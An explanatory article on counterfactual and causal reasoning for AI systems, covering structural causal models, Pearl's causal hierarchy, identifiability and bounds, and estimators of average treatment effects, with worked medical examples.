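# Counterfactual reasoning in AI systems and the prediction of what actions will cause

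## Background on causal models and counterfactual questions

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If I had taken the other road, I would have been home by six." People use counterfactuals to learn from mistakes, assign blame and credit, and explain why things happened. Philosophers, statisticians and economists each developed precise ways to define them, and since the 1990s computer scientists have turned that work into procedures a machine can run.

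Artificial intelligence needs this kind of reasoning for two tasks. A system that chooses actions, such as setting a drug dose or steering a robot, has to predict what each option would cause. Some judgments about a past action, such as whether it harmed a particular patient, depend on what would have happened to that patient otherwise. The two questions are easy to confuse because English uses "would" for both, but they require different calculations and can have different answers.

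### Three kinds of question

*Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) describes a driver who comes to a fork on the way home and can take either the freeway or a surface street, Sepulveda Boulevard. The driver takes Sepulveda, crawls through traffic, gets home an hour later and thinks, "I should have taken the freeway." In this example, X is the road and Y is the driving time.

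Suppose a log of many evening trips records each trip's route, X, and travel time, Y. P(y | x) is the probability that Y equals y among the trips where X happened to equal x. With x set to the freeway, it describes how long the logged freeway trips tended to last. A bystander who sees a car turn onto the freeway can use it to guess when the car will arrive. It can mislead a driver who is deciding whether to take the freeway, because many of the logged drivers may have taken it only on evenings when the radio reported it clear.

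At the fork, the driver wants to know how long the trip will take if they choose the freeway, regardless of what would normally determine that choice. This is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that X is set from outside the model. The answer is an interventional prediction, an average over all the evenings that look the same to the driver at the fork.

Once the trip on Sepulveda has taken an hour, the question becomes how long it would have taken on the freeway, on the same evening and with the same driver's habits. This is written P(y_x | x', y'), where y_x stands for the value Y would have had if X had been x, and x' and y' record what in fact happened, here Sepulveda and one hour. The hour may be evidence of a brush fire that slowed traffic across the area, or of a jam on Sepulveda alone, so an estimate made in hindsight can differ a good deal from the one made at the fork. The "do"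 notation cannot express this question, since P(driving time | do(freeway), driving time = one hour) would use one symbol for two different driving times. An experiment does not help either, because nobody can drive both roads at once, and another evening or another driver is only a substitute.

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow a starker example. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling tails instead of heads doesn't change your expected winnings, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, you would have won $10,000 by calling tails. This counterfactual applies only to that flip and gives you no reason to prefer tails on the next one.

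The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged three kinds of question in a "ladder of causation", with seeing at the bottom, doing in the middle and imagining at the top. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) pair seeing with supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in existing data. They pair doing with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and observes the results, but name no branch of machine learning for imagining. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same scheme, with multi-armed bandits (the simplest form of learning by trial) as its example of doing.

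*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) says that interventional questions typically look forward and counterfactual ones typically look back. Some counterfactual questions, however, are about the future. If a hospital plans to add 5 mg/l of insulin to whatever each patient already has, *Causal Inference in Statistics* classes the plan as counterfactual, because the final level depends on the level each patient would have had anyway. The better test is whether the question holds fixed something that the action would have changed, like the patient's existing insulin level or the length of the drive.

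### Structural causal models

A single structural causal model yields all three quantities. It consists of a set of variables V that the model explains, a set of background factors U that it leaves unexplained, a function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution P(U) over the background factors. Each function determines a variable's value from the variable's direct causes, or "parents", and its own background factors: v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i).

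Take a small medical example. Let X be the dose of a drug in milligrams and Y the fall in a patient's blood pressure. The equations are:

X = U_X

Y = 5X + U_Y

The dose depends on factors outside the model, and each milligram lowers blood pressure by 5. U_Y represents everything else that affects a patient's blood pressure during treatment, such as diet, stress and other medicines. It averages zero across patients and is independent of the dose. Given values for U_X and U_Y, the equations determine every other variable, so each setting of the background factors represents one particular patient. All the variation in the population comes from P(U).

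The graph of a model has a node for every variable and an arrow from A to B whenever A appears in the equation for B. In this example, the graph is X → Y. The graph shows which variables depend on which but leaves out the functions, so the 5 does not appear in it. Omitting an arrow from A to B is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because omitting it rules out a direct effect of A on B, while drawing it only allows for one. Most of the theory assumes that the arrows never form a loop.

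An intervention is an edit to the equations. The intervention do(X = 6) replaces the equation for X with X = 6 and leaves the equation for Y unchanged, so Y = 30 + U_Y, which averages 30. Structural equations run in one direction, from cause to effect. The equation for Y can be rearranged as X = (Y − U_Y)/5, but lowering someone's blood pressure by other means does not change the dose they swallowed. The model reflects this, because replacing the equation for Y leaves X = U_X unchanged.

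A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much observing a value can differ from setting it. An observer learns only the sum and the difference of two dice. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference is certain to be 0. If someone instead reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 with probability 1/6, the same as without the misreport. The sum and difference are related because both depend on the same dice, but changing the reported sum does not affect the difference.

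A common cause of an action and its outcome is called a confounder. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training program. Motivated and better-educated people are more likely to enroll, and they are also more likely to find work whether or not they enroll. Graduates would therefore be more likely to find work than other people even if the program taught them nothing.

Confounding can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical population in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Resistance usually comes with a visible symptom, and doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients who show it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would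 if nobody did. The records are misleading because about three quarters of the treated patients are resistant, compared with about one in twenty of the untreated. Assigning the drug at random would remove the link between resistance and treatment, which is why randomized experiments can measure P(y | do(x)) directly.

### Computing what would have happened

The calculation for a single case has three steps, which Pearl named abduction, action and prediction. An example of a single case is a patient who received 4 mg and whose blood pressure fell by 28.

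1. Abduction: infer the background factors from what happened. Since 28 = 5 × 4 + U_Y, this patient's factor is 8.
2. Action: change the model to fit the supposition. Replace the equation for the dose with X = 6.
3. Prediction: solve the changed model with the patient's own background factor. The fall is 5 × 6 + 8 = 38.

The same patient on 6 mg would have fallen by 38, while the average patient on 6 mg falls by 30. Which number to use depends on the question. A doctor choosing a dose for a new patient, about whom nothing else is known, should expect 30. Someone who wants to know what the first patient lost by getting the lower dose needs to compare the actual 28 with 38, which gives a loss of 10. Comparing it with the average of 30 would wrongly give a loss of 2. The forecast for that patient's next course of treatment on 6 mg is also 38 if the 8 reflects something lasting, but it may not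 be if the 8 reflects an unusually calm week.

Models with more equations work the same way. *Causal Inference in Statistics* follows a student named Joe through a model in which time in an after-school program (X) affects homework (H), and both affect an exam score (Y), all measured in standard deviations from the average:

H = 0.5X + U_H

Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y

Abduction from Joe's values of X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5 gives U_H = 0.75 and U_Y = 0.75. To find what Joe would have scored with twice the homework, the action step replaces the equation for H with H = 2, which removes U_H from the calculation. Joe's time in the program stays at 0.5 because homework does not cause it in this model. His score would have been 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.9.

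Often the evidence is too thin to pin down the background factors, so abduction gives a probability distribution over them instead of a single value. It updates P(u) on the evidence e to get P(u | e), and the prediction is then averaged over this distribution. In the drug example, we can ask how likely it is that the drug would have saved the patients who went without it and died. In that model a patient on the drug survives only if resistant, so the answer is the share of these dead patients who were resistant. It is about 2%, since most resistant patients got the drug and most of the resistant patients who did not get it survived anyway. Among the untreated patients who lived, only about 11% would have lived on the drug. The doctors were therefore withholding it from the right people, which could not have been inferred from the survival rates in the records or from those under a uniform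 policy.

### Where the ideas come from

The best-known philosophical account is David Lewis's, from 1973. It holds that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible worlds that contain A and are otherwise most similar to the actual one. It is hard to say what counts as similar. The philosopher Kit Fine pointed to the sentence "had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started." Most people accept it, but a world in which someone had disconnected the switch and no war followed looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, replies that pressing the button does not require disconnecting anything, so a minimal change to the model leaves the switch alone. Pearl is defending a rival theory, and Lewis later refined which similarities should count. The two theories are also closer than the dispute suggests.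 Pearl notes that the three-step procedure can be interpreted as shifting probability among possible worlds, provided that worlds with the same history count as equally similar.

Statisticians came to the subject through experiments. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them in 1974 to data from outside experiments. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with a treatment and Y(0) without it. Researchers can observe only one of them, so causal inference becomes a problem of missing data. This approach doesn't require an explanation of how the treatment works. Structural models came from econometrics in the 1940s, when Trygve Haavelmo and others wrote systems of equations meant to describe how an economy would respond to a change in policy. Pearl combined these models with graphs and defined counterfactuals by editing the equations.

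Wang and colleagues explain how potential outcomes and structural models largely translate into each other. To get potential outcomes from a structural model, one solves the edited equations, which for the blood-pressure patient gives Y(4) = 28 and Y(6) = 38. To go the other way, one lists all of a person's potential outcomes, calls the list that person's background factor, and defines the equation for Y so that it returns the entry matching the treatment. However, structural models usually assume that the background factors of different variables are independent, and this brings in assumptions about how outcomes under different actions relate to each other, which even a randomized experiment cannot check. For reasons like this, the statistician Philip Dawid developed a framework without counterfactuals that treats causal questions as questions about decisions and their observable consequences.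 This may be enough for choosing actions, but it is harder to see how it would handle the patient who got 4 mg and asks what would have happened with 6 mg.

### What the procedure demands of a learned system

In the examples so far, somebody wrote down the equations. A system that learns from data has to work out the equivalent for itself, starting with which variables cause which. Otherwise it can't tell which equation an action replaces or which other variables will change as a result. When there are no hidden confounders, a causal graph with its probabilities is enough to predict the effects of interventions, but counterfactuals require the structural equations themselves. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) follows this division. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that each step up the ladder requires stronger assumptions or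 data. There is also a proof that data from one level almost never settle questions at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues regard recovering a complete model as "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings, outside parts of the natural sciences, so most methods rely on partial knowledge.

Changing one mechanism must also leave the others unchanged. Researchers call this property autonomy or modularity, and the procedure depends on it. For example, setting the dose to 6 mg must leave the effect of each milligram at 5. Wang and colleagues warn that this property does not always hold in real systems. Giving a treatment may alter how patients behave or report their symptoms, and then the equation that fitted the old data no longer describes the outcome. An AI system that advises many people could plausibly have the same problem if they change their habits because of the advice.

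Lastly, the system needs a way to infer the background factors of a case from what it observed. This can be harder than in the blood-pressure example, where the factor adds to the effect of the dose and one subtraction recovers it. Suppose instead that patients differ in how strongly they respond to the drug, and that this patient's blood pressure falls by 7 for every milligram, with no added factor. A dose of 4 mg still produces the observed fall of 28, but on 6 mg the patient's blood pressure would have fallen by 42.

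## What data can and cannot settle about counterfactuals

Two models fitted the blood-pressure patient's record equally well, but one gave a fall of 38 on 6 mg and the other a fall of 42. A trial with several doses could decide between them. If each milligram has the same effect on everyone, results vary between patients by the same amount at every dose, but if patients differ in how strongly they respond, results vary more at higher doses. Other pairs of models predict the same results in every trial but still disagree about what would have happened to a particular patient.

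### One trial result, two explanations

Suppose researchers give a drug to a randomly chosen half of a large group of patients. In each half, 50% recover and 50% die.

Perhaps the drug does nothing, and half of the patients would recover either way. Or perhaps it saves half of the patients, who would otherwise die, and kills the other half, who would otherwise recover. In the second case, random assignment puts equal shares of both kinds of patient in each arm of the trial. The patients the drug saves recover in the treated arm, and the patients it would have killed recover in the untreated arm, so the recovery rate is 50% in both.

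Bareinboim and colleagues write equations for both possibilities. X is 1 if a patient takes the drug, Y is 1 if the patient recovers, and U_Y is a fair coin flip independent of who gets the drug.

No effect: Y = U_Y

Mixed effect: Y = U_Y if X = 1, and Y = 1 − U_Y if X = 0

For a patient who got the drug and died, abduction gives U_Y = 0 in both models. Without the drug, this patient would still have died in the no-effect model but would have recovered in the mixed-effect model. The probability that the drug caused the death is therefore 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, and the trial gives no reason to prefer either model. A larger trial would only measure the two 50% figures more precisely. Splitting the patients by age or sex would help only if it separated those who benefit from those who are harmed.

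*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* uses potential outcomes, where Y(1) is a patient's outcome with treatment and Y(0) is the same patient's outcome without it. A trial shows how each is distributed across patients, but not how the two are related within a patient.

Records of what patients choose for themselves sometimes add the missing information. *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) uses such records to rule out a mixed-effect model, in which the drug harms half the patients, as an alternative to a no-effect model. Suppose half the patients outside the trial choose the drug, and 80% of them recover, compared with 20% of those who decline it. A patient whom the drug harms can appear in these records only as a taker who died or a decliner who recovered. These two groups make up 20% of all patients, so the drug cannot harm half of them, and the mixed-effect model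 is false. The no-effect model remains possible, because healthier people may be more likely to choose the drug. If patients had chosen by flipping a coin, the records would have looked like the trial and could not have ruled out either model.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity is the normal case. Their theorem concerns the three levels of Pearl's ladder: seeing, doing and imagining. Two models agree at the level of doing if they give the same probabilities for every outcome under every intervention. To agree at the level of imagining, they must also give the same joint probabilities for outcomes under different interventions, such as the probability that a patient would recover with a drug and die without it.

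A higher level "collapses" to a lower one, relative to the true model, if every model that agrees with the true one at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. The answers at the lower level would then determine every answer at the higher one. For models with a finite number of discrete variables and no causal loops, the causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of models in which any such collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero.

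Lebesgue measure generalizes length, area and volume. To apply it, the proof represents all models that imply the same answer to every counterfactual question as a single point whose coordinates are probabilities. The models in which the levels collapse then take up no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper takes up no area. A model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. Researchers mean this when they say that the levels "almost always" remain distinct.

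Observational data alone never settle the effects of every intervention, because for every causal model there is another that matches all its observations and differs on the effect of some intervention. Experimental data do settle counterfactuals in a few exceptional cases. If everyone recovers with a drug and nobody recovers without it, the drug must have saved each patient who took it. These exceptions have measure zero among possible models, but they can still include systems people use, because real systems are not random draws and engineers build switches that behave in exactly this way. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) argues that text generation by a language model is another exception. In that account, the observational and counterfactual distributions take the same form as long as the question conditions only on the root variable, the one with no causes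 inside the model.

Without a collapse, the theorem guarantees only that at least one higher-level question cannot be answered from lower-level data. Many others may still be answerable.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) gives a small example that shows why exceptions are so rare. In the no-effect model, half of the patients always recover and half never do. If 1% of all patients are changed from always recovering to recovering only with the drug, and another 1% from never recovering to recovering only without it, both arms of the trial still show 50% recovery, but the answers to counterfactual questions change. A change like this is possible in almost any model with some randomness.

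More data of the same kind cannot help a researcher choose between the models, because data only improve estimates of the probabilities, which are the same in both models. More computation cannot help either, because it can only work out what follows from the data, and the answer does not follow. A larger neural network trained on the same trial may well output an answer about the dead patient, but that answer will depend on how its designers built and trained it. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) treats the shortfall as a quantity of information and measures how many additional bits are needed to specify the answers at a higher level once those at a lower level are known.

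Ibeling and Icard show that researchers cannot, in general, test whether the true model is one of the exceptions. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of statistical tests keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit and, if it is true, accepts it with a probability that approaches 1 as data accumulate. No assumption that would let researchers draw every counterfactual inference from experiments is verifiable, even if they know the order in which the variables occur and can run every possible experiment as often as they like. Experiments can still refute some of these assumptions, and researchers can have other grounds for believing them, such as knowledge of how a drug works.

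### How assumptions close the gap

A quantity is identifiable if every model that satisfies the stated assumptions and matches the available data gives it the same value. Finding two such models that give it different values is enough to show that it is not identifiable, as Shpitser and Pearl (2008) point out in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*. The no-effect and mixed-effect models are one such pair.

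Researchers most often use assumptions to infer the effect of an action from records. In a group of 1,000 patients, for example, half might have a mild form of a disease and half a severe form, and their doctors might give a drug mainly to the severe cases.

| Form of disease | Patients | Given the drug | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 10% | 90% | 60% |
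| Severe | 500 | 90% | 50% | 20% |

Of the 500 patients who got the drug, 54% recovered (45 mild cases and 225 severe). Of the 500 who did not, 56% recovered (270 mild cases and 10 severe). The drug looks slightly harmful, even though it raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points in both groups.

The adjustment formula corrects for the confounder, here the severity of the disease, Z:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

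Adjusting for severity means weighting the recovery rate at each level of severity by how common that level is among all patients, not just among those who got the drug. If everyone took the drug, 70% would recover (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), compared with 40% if nobody did (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5).

The formula is valid if Z satisfies the back-door criterion. The action must not affect any variable in Z, and Z must block every path in the causal graph that connects the action to the outcome through an arrow pointing into the action. In this example, severity must be the only reason treated and untreated patients would have had different outcomes even if they had all received the same treatment. The records alone cannot confirm this, because a model with an additional hidden confounder could produce the same table.

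Pearl's do-calculus generalizes this reasoning. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do", and the causal graph determines when each rule applies:

1. Add or remove an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome.
2. Exchange an intervention for an observation, when seeing a value and setting it have the same bearing on the outcome.
3. Add or remove an intervention that does not affect the outcome.

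The derivation of the adjustment formula starts by splitting the effect by severity: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). The drug does not change how severe the disease was beforehand, so P(z | do(x)) equals P(z) by rule 3. Among patients with the same severity, nothing else links the doctor's choice to recovery, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z) by rule 2.

The do-calculus can also find an answer where adjustment fails. Suppose doctors also considered how frail each patient looked, and nobody wrote that down. Adjusting for frailty is then impossible. But suppose the drug works only by changing the level of an enzyme, Z, and frailty has no influence on the enzyme except through the choice of drug. The rules then give the front-door formula:

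P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x' P(y | x', z) P(x')

P(z | x) gives the effect of the drug on the enzyme, which we can estimate directly from the records. The inner sum gives the effect of the enzyme on recovery, adjusted for whether the patient took the drug. Combining these two effects gives the effect of the drug on recovery, even though the patients' frailty is unknown.

If the drug affects recovery directly and a hidden factor influences both, no formula can give the drug's effect from the graph and the records. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with this graph and identical records, in which setting X (the drug) to 1 makes Y (recovery) equal 1 with probability 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other. The do-calculus is complete, meaning that if no sequence of its rules expresses an effect in terms of the available data, the effect is not identifiable from that graph and those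 data.

Shpitser and Pearl developed algorithms to find these formulas. The ID algorithm takes a causal graph and the distribution of the records, and either returns a formula for the effect of an action or reports that none exists. ID* does the same for counterfactuals, using the graph and the results of experiments. It draws a copy of the graph for each hypothetical world, gives all the copies the same background factors, and merges variables that must have the same value in different worlds. Then it tries to split the question into parts that each concern one world. Another algorithm, IDC*, handles questions that also take into account what actually happened. These algorithms are complete too, but they assume only the graph, so a further assumption about the equations may settle a question they can't answer.

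Some counterfactual questions are easy to answer, such as how many of the patients whom the doctors treated would have recovered without the drug. A trial of the same population would show that 400 out of 1,000 patients recover if nobody takes the drug. The records show that 280 of these 400 are among the 500 patients whom the doctors left untreated. The other 120 must be among the 500 treated patients, so 24% of the treated patients would have recovered without the drug, compared with the 54% who recovered with it. The calculation does not require knowing how severe each case was.

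In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim describe work on measuring quantities like this 24% directly through counterfactual randomization, in which the experimenter notes which option each person was about to take and then assigns one at random. Experiments of this kind can measure some counterfactual quantities but not others. They can't measure the share of patients who would recover with the drug and die without it, because that requires observing both outcomes in the same person. Yang and Bareinboim also find that graphical models that encode stronger assumptions can be used to answer more questions but are harder to prove wrong.

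### Bounds where no single answer exists

When the data and assumptions do not fix a single answer, they may still limit it to a range. An example is the probability that a patient who took a drug and recovered would not have recovered without it. This is called the probability of necessity and is written P(y'_x' | x, y), where x and y stand for taking the drug and recovering, and x' and y' for their opposites.

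Suppose a randomized trial finds that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it, as in the example of mild and severe cases. Every patient belongs to one of four types, according to how they would respond. Two mixtures of these types that fit the trial are:

| Type of patient | With the drug | Without it | Fewest saved | Most saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | Recovers | Recovers | 40% | 10% |
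| Saved by the drug | Recovers | Dies | 30% | 60% |
| Harmed by the drug | Dies | Recovers | 0% | 30% |
| Dies either way | Dies | Dies | 30% | 0% |

Let s be the share of patients the drug saves and h the share it harms. Patients who recover either way count equally in both arms, so the difference in recovery rates is s − h = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Since h cannot be negative, s is at least 0.3. The patients the drug saves are among both the 70% who recover with it and the 60% who die without it, so s is at most 0.6.

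Of the patients who took the drug and recovered, the fraction whom it saved is s/0.7. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. With p₁ for the recovery rate on the drug and p₀ for the rate without it, the general formula is:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived these bounds by linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values that a set of constraints allows. They also showed that the bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions. The table shows this for our example, since each end of the range corresponds to a mixture that fits the trial perfectly.

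A common assumption is that the drug harms nobody. This is an example of monotonicity, the assumption that an action can change an outcome in only one direction. If the drug harms nobody, h is 0, so s must be 0.3 and the probability of necessity is 0.43, the lower end of the range. The trial data are the same as before, so all of the added precision comes from the assumption.

Courts have used a similar calculation to decide whether an exposure, such as a toxic chemical, caused someone's disease. Many have asked whether the exposure at least doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl explain that, without confounding, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. If RR is above 2, the exposure is more likely than not to have been necessary for the disease. The rule is conservative because 1 − 1/RR is only the lower bound. In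 the drug trial, the ratio of the recovery rates is 1.75, which fails the test, although the probability of necessity could be as high as 0.86.

Data can refute monotonicity, the assumption that a drug harms nobody. If the assumption holds, the overall recovery rate when people choose for themselves must lie between the rate when nobody takes the drug and the rate when everyone does. In the records of mild and severe cases, 55% of all patients recovered, which is between the trial's rates of 40% without the drug and 70% with it. A rate of 80% would have refuted the assumption, provided that the trial and the records covered the same population. A drug that harms some patients can still pass this test.

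More detailed data also narrow the range. Suppose the trial recorded how severe each case was and found the same recovery rates as in the earlier table. The drug can save at most 40% of the mild cases, because 60% recover without it, and at most 50% of the severe cases, because only 50% recover with it. This lowers the maximum share of all patients the drug could save from 60% to 45%, and the upper bound on the probability of necessity from 0.86 to 0.64.

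These ranges apply to patients who got the drug at random. The patients doctors chose to treat were mostly severe cases. Of these treated patients, 54% recovered, and 24% would have recovered without the drug. Without using the data on severity, the probability of necessity for those who recovered is between 0.56 and 1. Records alone, however many, cannot narrow the range from 0 to 1. Outcomes with more than two categories leave more room for disagreement, and a good answer from a person or a language model may have to be a range or "the data do not settle this."

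### Dawid's objection and the replies

Philip Dawid, who developed the framework without counterfactuals, argued in 2000 that researchers should avoid them because nobody can observe them and conclusions about them may depend on assumptions that nobody can check. He proposed a principle, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, that two models should lead to the same conclusions if observation cannot distinguish them. The no-effect and mixed-effect models lead to opposite conclusions about the patient who took the drug and died, so a statistician who followed this principle would draw neither.

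Pearl, in *Comment*, published with Dawid's article, replied that some of these assumptions do have testable consequences, as monotonicity does. He also argued that a false assumption does no harm if the conclusion resting on it has no practical consequences, and that if the conclusion does have practical consequences, they will reveal whether the assumption was right. The second claim does not always hold. A court's verdict on whether a drug killed a patient has serious consequences, but they need not reveal whether the verdict was correct.

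Pearl's reply is more convincing for events that repeat. One of Dawid's examples was "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" Pearl interprets a "yes" as a prediction that this person should be more likely than average to benefit from aspirin next time. Researchers could test this by following people through many headaches, with and without aspirin. Suppose the 50% trial were about headaches instead of a deadly disease, and people's responses were stable. In the mixed-effect model, each person would get relief only with the drug or only without it, while in the no-effect model each person would get relief always or never. Observing each person through a few headaches, some treated and some not, would be enough to tell the models apart. But if a new coin flip determines each response, the two models again predict the same data. The test also can't be used when the outcome is death,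 because it requires observing the same person repeatedly.

Pearl also distinguishes between testing a theory's answers and testing every term it uses to reach them. Mathematicians use imaginary numbers to prove facts about real ones, and statisticians can likewise use counterfactuals to derive results about ordinary experiments. This is a good defense of counterfactuals as a tool, but it doesn't show that there is evidence to answer the question about the dead patient.

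Dawid renewed the objection when Pearl and others proposed using counterfactuals to choose treatments. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call that approach "dangerously misguided" and argue that a doctor should consider only the outcomes that each treatment would bring about. For a new patient in the 50% trial, the chance of recovery is the same with or without the drug under both models, so if recovery is all that matters, the doctor does not need to know which model is true.

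Pearl and Scott Mueller gave an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seemed to reveal that a treatment was harmful. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the records of what patients chose. It proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, both kinds of analysis always agree on whether there is harm when they use the same data.

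The test of monotonicity shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of patients recover when they choose for themselves, but only 70% recover when everyone must take the drug. Those who would have taken it anyway do equally well in both situations. The whole drop must come from those who would have declined it, so the drug harms more of them than it helps. This is an average effect, so we can find it without knowing both potential outcomes for any individual.

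A decision-maker may still care about more than the number of recoveries. Some people think it is worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that someone with such preferences can choose coherently, and argues that statisticians should not dictate which preferences people may have. That answers the charge that the approach is irrational, but after the 50% trial, this decision-maker would still not know whether the drug harms nobody or half of the patients.

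## Estimating the average effect of an action from data

The average effect of a drug is enough for someone who cares only about how many patients recover. A randomized trial measures it directly, but often nobody has run one, and the only evidence is records of which patients took the drug and what happened to them.

### One outcome is always missing

Each record gives a person's characteristics before the action (Z), the action (X, 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment) and the outcome (Y). Y is only one of the person's two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0). The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone, and the conditional average treatment effect is the mean over people with the same characteristics. To estimate either, a method has to fill in the missing outcomes using data from people who received the other action. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani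 and Cresswell, 2026) sets out the usual assumptions under which this works.

One assumption is that there are no unmeasured confounders, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who received the action is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Suppose frail patients are 20 percentage points less likely to recover, and nobody recorded frailty. If half of the treated patients are frail, but only a quarter of the untreated patients with the same severity are, the drug will look 5 points worse than it is (20 × 0.25). Adding more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this error.

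Overlap is the assumption that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each action. If doctors never gave a drug to mild cases, the records cannot show how mild cases do on it. A model will still produce an estimate for mild cases, but only by extrapolating from severe ones.

The last assumption, no interference, is that one person's outcome does not depend on what other people received. Vaccines violate it because an unvaccinated person whose neighbors are vaccinated is less likely to catch the disease. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people within a town therefore understates the benefit of vaccinating everyone. The action must also mean the same thing for everyone. If "surgery" covers two different operations, the estimate applies to a particular mix of the two, and another hospital may use a different mix.

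When these assumptions hold, the adjustment formula gives the average effect. Applying it takes a few lines of arithmetic if there is only one characteristic to adjust for, such as severity. But when there are dozens, most combinations appear in the data once or never, so researchers have to estimate parts of the formula with statistical models. The methods below differ in which parts they model.

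### Modeling the outcome or weighting the records

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, half have mild cases and half have severe ones. The drug raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points in both groups, but it looks slightly harmful in the records because doctors gave it to 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones.

One way to recover the true effect is to model the outcome:

1. Fit one model that predicts recovery from severity among treated patients, and another among untreated patients.
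2. Use both models to predict two outcomes for every patient, whichever action that patient received.
3. Average the differences.

The predictions average 70% with the drug and 40% without it, the same as the adjustment formula gave.

An analyst can also fit a single model with the action as one of its inputs. This assumes that outcomes with and without treatment share a functional form, as *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) notes. A machine-learning model may also give the action little weight if the other inputs predict the outcome well, which shrinks the estimated effect toward zero. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) describes separate models for treated and untreated cases as the common solution.

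Inverse-probability weighting models how people came to receive each action, rather than modeling the outcome. It estimates each patient's probability of receiving the action they received, then weights their record by 1 divided by that probability. For example, a treated mild case that had a 10% chance of treatment counts ten times.

| Group | Records | Recovered | Weight | Weighted records | Weighted recoveries |
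|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, drug | 50 | 45 | 10 | 500 | 450 |
| Severe, drug | 450 | 225 | 1.11 | 500 | 250 |
| Mild, no drug | 450 | 270 | 1.11 | 500 | 300 |
| Severe, no drug | 50 | 10 | 10 | 500 | 100 |

After weighting, each treatment group contains equal numbers of mild and severe cases, as in a randomized trial. Recovery is 700 out of 1,000 with the drug and 400 out of 1,000 without it, so the estimated effect is again 30 percentage points. But weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few records. One more recovery among the treated mild cases would raise it by one point, nine times as much as one more among the treated severe cases.

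### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome models and uses weights to correct their mistakes. Let m₁(z) and m₀(z) be the predicted outcomes with and without treatment for someone with characteristics z, and let e(z) be the estimated probability of treatment. The estimate is the average over all records of

m₁(z) − m₀(z) + x(y − m₁(z))/e(z) − (1 − x)(y − m₀(z))/(1 − e(z))

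The first two terms are the outcome-model estimate. The other two weight each person's prediction error by the inverse probability of the action that person received.

Suppose the outcome models ignore severity and predict the raw averages for everyone, 54% with the drug and 56% without it. Among the 50 treated mild cases, 45 recovered and the model predicted 27, an error of +18. Among the 450 treated severe cases, 225 recovered and the model predicted 243, an error of −18. Weighting turns these errors into +180 and −20, which sum to 160, or 16% of the 1,000 patients. The corrected recovery rate with the drug is 54 + 16 = 70%, as it should be. The same calculation for untreated patients lowers their rate from 56% to 40%.

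Suppose instead that the outcome models are right, but the analyst wrongly assumes that everyone had a 50% chance of treatment. The prediction errors then add up to zero within each group, so the correction is zero even with the wrong weights, and the estimate is still correct. If both parts are wrong in these ways, the correction is zero when it should not be, and the drug again looks 2 points harmful.

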